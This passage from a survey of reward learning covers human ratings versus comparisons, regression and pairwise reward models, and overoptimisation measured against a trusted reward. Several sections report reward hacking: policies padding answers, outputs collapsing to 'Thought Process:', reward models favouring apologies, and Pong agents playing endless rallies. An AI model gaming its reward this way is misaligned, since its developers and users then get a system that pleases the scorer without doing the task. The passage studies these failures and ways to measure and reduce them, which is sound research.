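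This version still has a practical advantage. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and training weights each logged output by its rating, even a translation rated 0.1 becomes more probable. If the regression predicted 0.4 for that translation, subtracting the prediction makes the weight negative. In machine translation simulations that Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite, the doubly robust objective did best and narrowed the gap between learning from a log and learning from live feedback. They wrote that the bias and noise reduction from replacing user feedback with an estimator were "yet to be quantified".

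### Eight hundred translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) compared ratings with estimates in practice in an earlier study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to know how to collect feedback reliable enough to learn from, after a translation system had failed to learn from online customers' star ratings.

Two systems each translated the same 400 German sentences from TED talks, producing 800 English translations. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the two translations of each sentence, with the option of stating no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to measure how consistent each student was.

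The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The lower three values for ratings were calculated after *normalising*, which means subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of their ratings. This makes a 3 from a harsh rater comparable to a 5 from a generous one.

| Agreement between raters | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise choices |
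|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before normalising | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Everyone, after normalising | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

In this study, people agreed with each other almost as much in their raw ratings as in their comparisons, although researchers often assume that people compare more reliably than they rate. Normalising the ratings, which has no counterpart for choices, put them slightly ahead. People agreed with their own earlier answers more when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, except when two translations were similar or similarly bad.

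The higher figures after filtering call for some caution, because removing items on which people disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining answers are more accurate. Keeping eight of sixteen raters, or five of fourteen, also leaves few opinions about each translation.

Kreutzer and colleagues next trained two reward estimators with the same kind of neural network. One used regression on the normalised and averaged ratings, and the other used pairwise fitting on the share of people who preferred each translation. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predicted rewards with the number of edits each translation needed to match a reference translation. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.22 for regression and 0.13 for pairwise fitting. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimators ordered about 57% and 54% of pairs correctly. The edit count measures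 similarity to only one reference, so agreement with human opinion may have been better.

Finally, they used each kind of reward to adapt a general translation system to TED talks. They measured the result in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match reference translations. To isolate the effect of human noise, they repeated the experiment with noise-free scores calculated from the references.

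| Reward used for training | BLEU with noise-free scores | BLEU with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The 800 ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator from pairwise fitting | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Estimator from regression | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Unlimited direct scores | 32.5 | – |

The system trained on the regression estimator improved by 1.1 points, more than twice as much as the system trained directly on the ratings, even though the estimator ordered pairs of translations only a little better than chance. Many slightly informative rewards can together improve a system, but the improvement here was only a fifth of what unlimited clean scores produced.

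### Where the improvement came from

Removing noise from the ratings was not the main reason regression did better. When Kreutzer and colleagues used 800 noise-free scores directly, the system reached only 27.5, the same as with the raw human ratings.

A more likely reason is that the estimator could score translations nobody had rated. Training directly on the ratings could only make the 800 logged translations more or less probable, while training with the estimator let the system produce five new translations of a sentence at a time and receive a reward for each. Kreutzer and colleagues kept these close to the system's most likely outputs, because the estimator was less reliable elsewhere. The two methods also used different training objectives, which may explain part of the gap in results.

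The estimator also had the advantage of extra training data that did not come from human raters. Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations of general text, scored automatically against references, to keep the network from memorising the small set of ratings. In the best setting, about four out of five training batches came from these translations, so much of the estimator's ability to judge translations may have come from them too.

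Two further runs would separate these explanations. Training with an estimator fitted only to the 90,000 automatic scores would show how much the human ratings contributed. Using an estimator to score only the 800 logged translations would show whether smoothing the ratings helps when the system can't explore. Without these runs, the result is good evidence that the whole training procedure works with an estimator, but weak evidence that it works because of the human ratings.

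Comparing regression with pairwise fitting is cleaner, since both estimators had the extra data and both allowed exploration. Regression led by 0.3 points. Kreutzer and colleagues connect this with the greater reliability of normalised ratings, but regression also led by 0.4 points with noise-free scores, so unreliable raters can't be the main reason. A rating contains more information than a choice, and 800 ratings cover twice as many training examples as 400 pairs. Selecting more reliable raters also seems to have mattered less than expected. Restricting the ratings to the eight most consistent people raised the estimator's correlation from 0.22 to 0.23 and left BLEU at 28.1.

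### Ten levels or two

The argument for keeping the size of an evaluation assumes that people use a scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers judged each move as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but nobody told the workers.

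When choosing between good and bad, people repeated their earlier judgement 76% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 10, they repeated the exact number only 25% of the time, but came within one point 58% of the time and within two points 78% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed. Allowing a two-point mismatch doesn't give the scale an unfair advantage, because two random numbers from 0 to 10 are that close 40% of the time, while two random good-or-bad judgements match half the time.

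People still used the 0-to-10 scale differently from one another, and each person's use of it drifted over time. Of the 45 people who used the scale, 27 rated the repeated clips, taken together, significantly differently the second time, compared with 15 of the 45 who had two options. Rating from 0 to 10 took hardly any longer, as both groups spent about 30 minutes on the whole task.

Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot, where returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on the raw ratings minus 5 did about 0.9 points worse than agents trained on binary feedback. Subtracting 5 works badly for a generous rater who gives 6 to poor moves and 9 to good ones, because the poor moves then get a reward of +1. The agent chooses the move with the highest predicted reward, so if unrated moves start at 0,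 it keeps choosing a poor move over them.

To correct for this, Yu and colleagues developed STEADY, a method that sorts each person's ratings into a high group and a low group, placing each new rating where it makes the groups more distinct. Ratings in the high group become positive rewards and those in the low group become negative, so the generous rater's 6 counts as disapproval. The size of the reward depends on how far the rating lies from the middle of its group, and in which direction.

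Agents trained with STEADY earned 4.2 points more than those trained on binary feedback, 5.1 more than those trained on the raw numbers, and 6.1 more than those trained on comparisons of each rating with the person's recent average. The last two results suggest that agents needed both parts of the method, which keeps the size of a rating and adjusts for each person's zero point. Raw numbers lack the adjustment, and comparing ratings with a recent average discards their size.

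Yu and colleagues did not try the simple normalization that Kreutzer and colleagues used, so a method as complicated as STEADY may not be necessary. They also developed and tested STEADY on the same data, and the workers watched recordings instead of teaching the agents live. The result supports using numerical ratings, provided they are adjusted for each person.

### Ratings as numbers and as categories

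If ratings have several levels, a designer can fit them either as numbers or as categories. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) tried a combination of both in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. They trained simulated robots and other control agents on six tasks, using 2,000 ratings with two to six levels. The loss adds a classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$ and a regression loss $L_{\text{reg}}$, with weights that the model learns:

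$$L = \frac{L_{\text{class}}}{2\lambda_c^2} + \log\lambda_c + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_r^2} + \log\lambda_r$$

A large λ reduces the weight of its loss but raises the logarithm, so the model can't escape both losses by making λ enormous.

Averaged over ten runs, the combination beat classification alone on all six tasks. It also beat most versions with fixed weights or a single loss. On two tasks, balancing a pole and walking, regression alone or equal weights did slightly better at some numbers of levels. With a suitable number of levels, agents trained on the combined reward outperformed agents trained on the task's true reward. But choosing the number of levels after seeing the results favours the combination, because it was tested with five different numbers of levels on each task.

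Wu and colleagues used a classifier that penalises larger rating errors more heavily. It gives each behaviour a single score between 0 and 1 and assigns ratings to intervals of that score. With four equal intervals and their published settings, the loss for a top-rated behaviour is about 2.5 if its score is 0.6, in the second-highest interval, and about 18 if its score is 0.1, in the lowest. They attribute the gain from regression to classification ignoring the order of ratings, so that mistaking a 4 for a 3 is penalised as much as mistaking it for a 1. That is true of ordinary classification but not of their classifier, so the gain probably has another source, such as the smoother targets that regression provides.

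A program generated the ratings by applying fixed boundaries to the true reward, and the researchers added no errors, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of noise. The results suggest that the two losses contain complementary information even when the ratings are perfect.

### Regression and pairwise fitting in language models

For language models, the usual options are regression on ratings and fitting to pairwise choices. Comparing them fairly is difficult because most datasets contain only ratings or only choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers to a prompt separately on a five-level scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

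Three to five people judged most pairs. Their raw agreement on the choices, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. This raised agreement to 0.84, but as with the translations, selecting judgements this way guarantees higher agreement. They also dropped pairs without a clear winner, leaving 6,766 pairs for training.

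Every reward model started from the same base, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and was tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The score is the percentage of pairs the model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on five qualities, including helpfulness | 92.4 |
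| Pairwise fitting, direction of choice only | 91.5 |
| Pairwise fitting with a margin | 91.5 |
| Pairwise fitting, scaled by strength | 92.7 |

Regression leads ordinary pairwise fitting by 1.5 points, but most of that lead comes from information rather than from the loss function. A plain choice doesn't record whether an answer was slightly or much better. The scaled version multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength *m* of the preference, from 1 to 3:

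$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -\,m\,\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat r(y_{\text{rejected}})-\hat r(y_{\text{chosen}})\big)}$$

When a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones, the gap to regression shrinks to 0.3 points. With about 3,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. How the model uses preference strength also matters. The margin version subtracts *m* from the preferred answer's lead, so a stronger preference requires a larger lead. It scored no better overall than ignoring strength.

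Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tried turning ratings into choices by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's. In early experiments, models fitted to these choices did poorly. The researchers suspect that people who rate answers one at a time apply different standards from people who compare them. Collecting feedback in the form the model will use may therefore be safer than converting it later.

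*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares pairwise Bradley-Terry models with classifiers rather than regression models. The classifiers learn from the same choices but treat each answer separately as a winner or a loser. Averaged over five runs, they generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models on two datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. An existing reward model served as the judge. Comparisons between answers to different prompts also produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were very similar.

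Metz and colleagues also found no clear winner between ratings and comparisons on simulated robots. They fitted ratings by regression and comparisons by pairwise fitting, with 10,000 stretches of behaviour. The simulation slightly favoured comparisons because it left out pairs that were almost equally good, but other kinds of feedback still matched or surpassed them in a range of tasks.

### Choosing a form of reward

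Raw ratings are the better reward when noise is low, or when the agent can collect several new ratings of each behaviour. Romoff and colleagues' robots performed 8% worse with estimated rewards when there was no noise, and in the example with grouped translations, the raw average did better with four or more ratings each. These conditions are common in small, repetitive tasks but rare in language, where almost every output is new.

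Regression is preferable when ratings are few and noisy, similar behaviours deserve similar rewards, and the designer can put everyone's ratings on one scale. Regression also gives scores an absolute meaning. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' regression scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, like the ratings, so a designer could discard every answer that scored below 3. Their best pairwise model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which can only be compared with scores for other answers to the same prompt. An agent that controls the length of its episodes, such as the circling agents, also needs an absolute scale.

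If each rater gives only two or three ratings, a designer can't estimate that person's average well enough to normalise the ratings. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still prefer the same answer. Choices can also separate answers that have equal ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. Good-or-bad judgements are safer for an algorithm like TAMER if nobody will adjust the numbers, as the robot experiment showed.

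When a designer can collect both ratings and choices, training on one and then the other may work better than using either alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained their regression model further with scaled pairwise fitting, which raised its RewardBench score from 93.0 to 93.7, and to 94.1 after they extrapolated the change in the model's weights. Ordinary pairwise fitting instead lowered the score to 92.7, so the additional choices helped only when training also used the strength of each preference.

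## Reward models tested against a trusted reward

A reward model with a high score on RewardBench ranks recorded answers well, but it may misjudge the new answers that a policy produces when trained on it. To check this, experimenters need a *trusted reward*, often called the gold reward, which they treat as true and hide from the agent. They fit a reward estimator to a limited number of comparisons, usually answered according to the trusted reward, and train a policy on the estimator's predictions alone. During training, they score the policy with both the estimator and the trusted reward. If the predicted score keeps rising while the trusted score falls, researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

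### Atari games and simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this design to Atari games and to simulated robots with many joints. The trusted reward was the game's score or the robot task's standard reward. While the agent learned from predicted reward, a judge compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the software refitted the estimator to all the comparisons so far. In some runs the judges were people, mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. In others the judge was a program that always preferred the clip with more trusted reward.

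The researchers hid the ends of episodes from the agent and replaced them with a penalty, because an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. This also kept the agent from gaining by making its episodes longer or shorter, as the circling agents had.

On eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 of the program's comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the estimator gave some reward to whatever usually comes before a high reward, which guides an agent earlier than the true reward does. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except with the four-legged Ant, where human feedback worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions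 asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 of the program's comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. In Qbert, the agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, they did better than agents trained on the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the comparison for any one task could be partly luck.

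The estimator failed when it learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong, some agents trained with it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones, so the estimator learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them.

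### Measured curves of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure systematically how far a policy can be optimized for predicted reward before the trusted reward stops improving. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the trusted reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. They then trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.

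They optimised against the estimators in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a policy writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. The policy itself doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two formulas fit the trusted score, measured relative to the starting policy's average. Setting each formula's derivative to zero gives its peak.

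| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
| Distance *d* at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Score back to zero at | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

Here α and β depend on the estimator and the method. In an invented example of best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the trusted score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, which take more than forty times as much computing, the trusted score falls to 1.16 while the predicted score keeps rising.

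Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, so the trusted reward peaked higher and later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a much better result, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

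Gao and colleagues calculated that if the true reward and the estimator's errors were independent and normally distributed, the trusted score would rise more slowly than predicted but would never fall. They attribute the fall they measured mainly to distribution shift.

### Later tests of the curves

Some methods train a policy directly on recorded choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the trusted reward for such methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the policy's win rate with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Omitting the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

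Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, of which a share *p* suits any given prompt. A policy that learns only from the comparisons can't, on average, do better than picking the best of those answers. Together with a limit *K* on the KL divergence, this caps the average gain in true reward:

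$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The cap rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 37%. The formula also suggests that the distance a designer lets the policy move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a trusted model with 70 billion parameters and estimators with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest trusted score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest estimator, $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ each explained 99% of the variation without label noise, and $\log M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger estimators without noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they are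 weaker evidence about which logarithmic curve is right.

The theory also doesn't cover the fall in trusted reward. In the construction that comes close to the cap, the estimate is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising harder against it never lowers the average true reward. A real estimator can be worse than this one. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and didn't train a new one.

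### When the trusted reward is a model

A trusted model can make the same errors as the estimator it is supposed to check. If both overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer and longer answers will raise both scores, and the experiment will count padding as improvement. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments they saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They also point out that their design leaves out any difference between what a rater marks as better and what the rater wants.

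The error can also go the other way. A policy under strong optimisation may produce answers that are as unusual for the trusted model as for the estimator, so part of a fall in the trusted score could be the trusted model's error. The curves measure exactly how much the two models disagree, but they measure harm to people only to the extent that the trusted model's scores match people's judgments.

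Game scores and answer keys avoid this problem, and experiments that use them confirm the divergence. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Agrawal in which the reward came from a model built to score individual steps of reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, fell from 71% to 31%. In an experiment by Zhao, the language model that judged the answers gave too much credit to phrases that introduce reasoning, and as a result 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

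### Accuracy and the quality of the policy

A more accurate reward model usually improves best-of-n sampling, because the method depends only on how the model ranks answers from a fixed policy. A model that ranks them perfectly always finds the best answer in the sample. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four in most of its categories. It also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each problem in seven sets of tasks, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

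In reinforcement learning, the link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker. The same researchers used PPO with 17 reward models to train policies, starting from one that averaged 54.1 over nine sets of tasks. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on the preference data. Policies did much worse when the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy, even if the reward model had one of the top benchmark scores. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality.

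Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this. Accuracy counts how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, while the speed of learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. A language model turns an internal score for each possible output into a probability. In the simplest case, with a separate internal score $\theta_y$ for each answer *y*, training changes it at the rate

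$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $\bar r$ the average predicted reward. If the predictions for all the answers the policy tends to write are close to the average, hardly anything changes. Here is an invented example with three equally probable answers:

| Answer | True reward | Accurate but flat model | Less accurate, steeper model |
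|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the steeper one ranks B and C in the wrong order. Yet at the start of training, the steeper model raises the average true reward twenty times as fast, because it scores A much higher than the other answers and swapping the two worse answers does little harm.

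Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward model's predictions over the policy's own answers. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. Because the variance depends on the policy's answers, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

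In the example, a designer could multiply the flat model's rewards by 25. GRPO rescales rewards automatically when it divides by the group's standard deviation, and the policy would then learn about a third faster from the accurate model than from the other. Rescaling may help less with real models, because dividing by a very small spread also magnifies any noise in the scores.

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. An existing reward model served as the trusted reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset, and made a sixth by squeezing the trusted scores together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

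| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Trusted scores, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Trusted reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Learning was significantly slower with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one estimator improved the trusted score faster than training on the trusted reward itself. In longer runs, the trusted score levelled off sooner with the estimators and could fall.

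After one pass, the improvement in trusted reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations come from six reward models. One of them, the squeezed model, has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance by design, so it must account for much of the negative correlation. The five fitted estimators ranked in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so we can't tell from them which of the two mattered. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the improvement, with a correlation of 0.94.

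A second experiment with four public reward models shows why variance alone isn't enough. The least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in predicted reward, but not the largest rise in trusted reward. The best reward model differed between policies.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claim that moderately accurate reward models give better policies than the most accurate ones. They found this when they trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

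The evidence for this paradox is weak. The trained policies were scored by other reward models, which were right only 70%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three qualities. The most accurate reward models used in training were nearly as accurate, at 69%, 77% and 70%, so the scores can't reliably show that a policy trained on one of them is worse than another policy. All the results also come from a single dataset.

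Several newer papers claim that their benchmarks predict policy quality better than plain accuracy does. *R-Align* (2026) tests reward models that write out their reasons, and also checks whether those reasons are sound. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies on one benchmark, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely even if accuracy matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a similar advantage for a benchmark of individual users' preferences.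 In each case, the people who built the measure also ran the comparison, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Accuracy plausibly predicts policy quality better when researchers measure it on answers and qualities close to those the policy is trained for.

### Penalties and ensembles

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. With a stronger penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point, its trusted score was no higher than without a penalty. Its predicted score was higher, so the gap between the two scores was wider. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty takes almost no extra computation, but if it is too strong, the policy settles before it has improved as much as it could.

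In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested penalties together with ensembles. They fitted five reward models to the same comparisons, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The trusted reward was a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fitted to human preferences.

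There are several ways to combine the five scores. Suppose four models give a bad answer 2 and the fifth gives it 0, while all five give a good answer 1.4. The bad answer has the higher mean, 1.6 against 1.4. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score instead, so the good answer wins by 1.4 to 0. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, the bad answer gets 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 1.28, while the good answer stays at 1.4 because its scores have no variance.

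In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final trusted score by about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but taking the ensemble's mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated what remained without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

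Coste and colleagues say that their method eliminates overoptimisation, but their experiments cover a limited amount of training and one trusted model. An ensemble also can't detect errors that all its members share. Fitting and scoring with five models takes five times as much compute as with one, but much less than pretraining a larger reward model. The ensemble's improvement added to the gains from using a larger model or more data.

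### Renewed feedback

Gao and colleagues also derived what their reinforcement learning formula implies if a designer collects new comparisons and fits a new estimator *k* times along the way. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the trusted score at distance *d* becomes

$$d\,\big(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\big)$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, this is 1 + log *k* times the single-round score. Three rounds would slightly more than double the gain, and a fourth would add about 70% as much as the third. They didn't test the prediction and expected it to fail for very short rounds.

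*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran repeated rounds of RLHF with a trusted reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward estimators got closer to the trusted reward, but it never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after about three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, because a policy carried over from the previous round can keep behaviour it learned from the old estimator's mistakes. However, restarting gives the policy less freedom to improve.

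A designer may also try to update the reward model without relying only on new ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. The study proposes adjusting the reward model during training according to the policy's internal states. These states looked clearly different between eight answers that exploited the reward and eight normal ones, but the sample is small, and a new kind of exploit might look different from those eight.

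Collecting new human feedback can be cheap when each judgement is quick. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the researchers asked for fewer comparisons per step as training went on. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Reading a long answer from a language model takes much longer than watching a two-second clip, so the same number of comparisons would cost far more.

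## Deployed systems that optimise predicted user satisfaction

Contractors are paid to compare clips or answers, but most users of a video app or a chat assistant give no feedback, so a company that wants to train on users' satisfaction has to predict it. Unlike most researchers, the company can then release the trained system to a random share of its users and measure how they react.

### Who gives feedback

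*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu et al., 2022) describes a commercial recommendation platform where users answer about 2% of the satisfaction surveys they see, and only one in thousands of recorded interactions comes with an answer. Answers are rarer still on the short-video platform of the Chinese company Kuaishou, where a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of viewers tap it. That gives less than one answer per 10,000 views (Li, He et al., 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot receive a heart.

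A reward estimator fitted to user feedback can predict the missing ratings, but the people who gave feedback may not be typical. On Christakopoulou and colleagues' platform, most ratings are high, possibly because people tend to rate things they liked.

Suppose a share *s* of users are satisfied with a video, and satisfied users answer the survey with probability $a_+$ and dissatisfied users with probability $a_-$. The share $\hat s$ of satisfied users among those who answer then follows from

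$$\frac{\hat s}{1-\hat s} = \frac{a_+}{a_-}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If 60% of a video's viewers are satisfied and they answer three times as often as the others, 82% of the answers are positive. This doesn't change the ranking of videos as long as $a_+/a_-$, the ratio of satisfied viewers' response rate to dissatisfied viewers' response rate, is the same for all of them. But suppose another video satisfies 70% of its viewers, and its satisfied and dissatisfied viewers answer equally often. An estimator fitted to the answers will rank the first video higher, 82% to 70%, and more answers of the same kind won't correct the error.

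A common remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability that a user like that one answers. If satisfied users answer 3% of the time and dissatisfied users 1%, an answer from a dissatisfied user counts three times as much as one from a satisfied user, and the estimate returns to 60%. The company can calculate these probabilities if they depend only on things it records, such as how often someone uses the app, but not if they depend on satisfaction itself, because it doesn't know how many of the users who didn't answer were satisfied.

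### Star ratings and search behaviour on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes a large set of poor-quality ratings from eBay. Visitors could rate the Spanish translation of an English product title from one to five stars, and they gave 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles, and their ratings correlated at −0.05 with the users' ratings. The experts barely agreed with one another either, so we can't conclude from the low correlation alone that the users were wrong. But three other experts, who only had to accept or reject 2,000 of the users' ratings, accepted just 42%, mostly high ones. One translated title for bean seeds had one star from users and an average of 4.7 from experts. Users may have been rating the product, its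 picture or their purchase, and some may have given false ratings on purpose.

The researchers started with a general translation system that had never seen product titles and tried several ways of training it on the ratings:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.2 |
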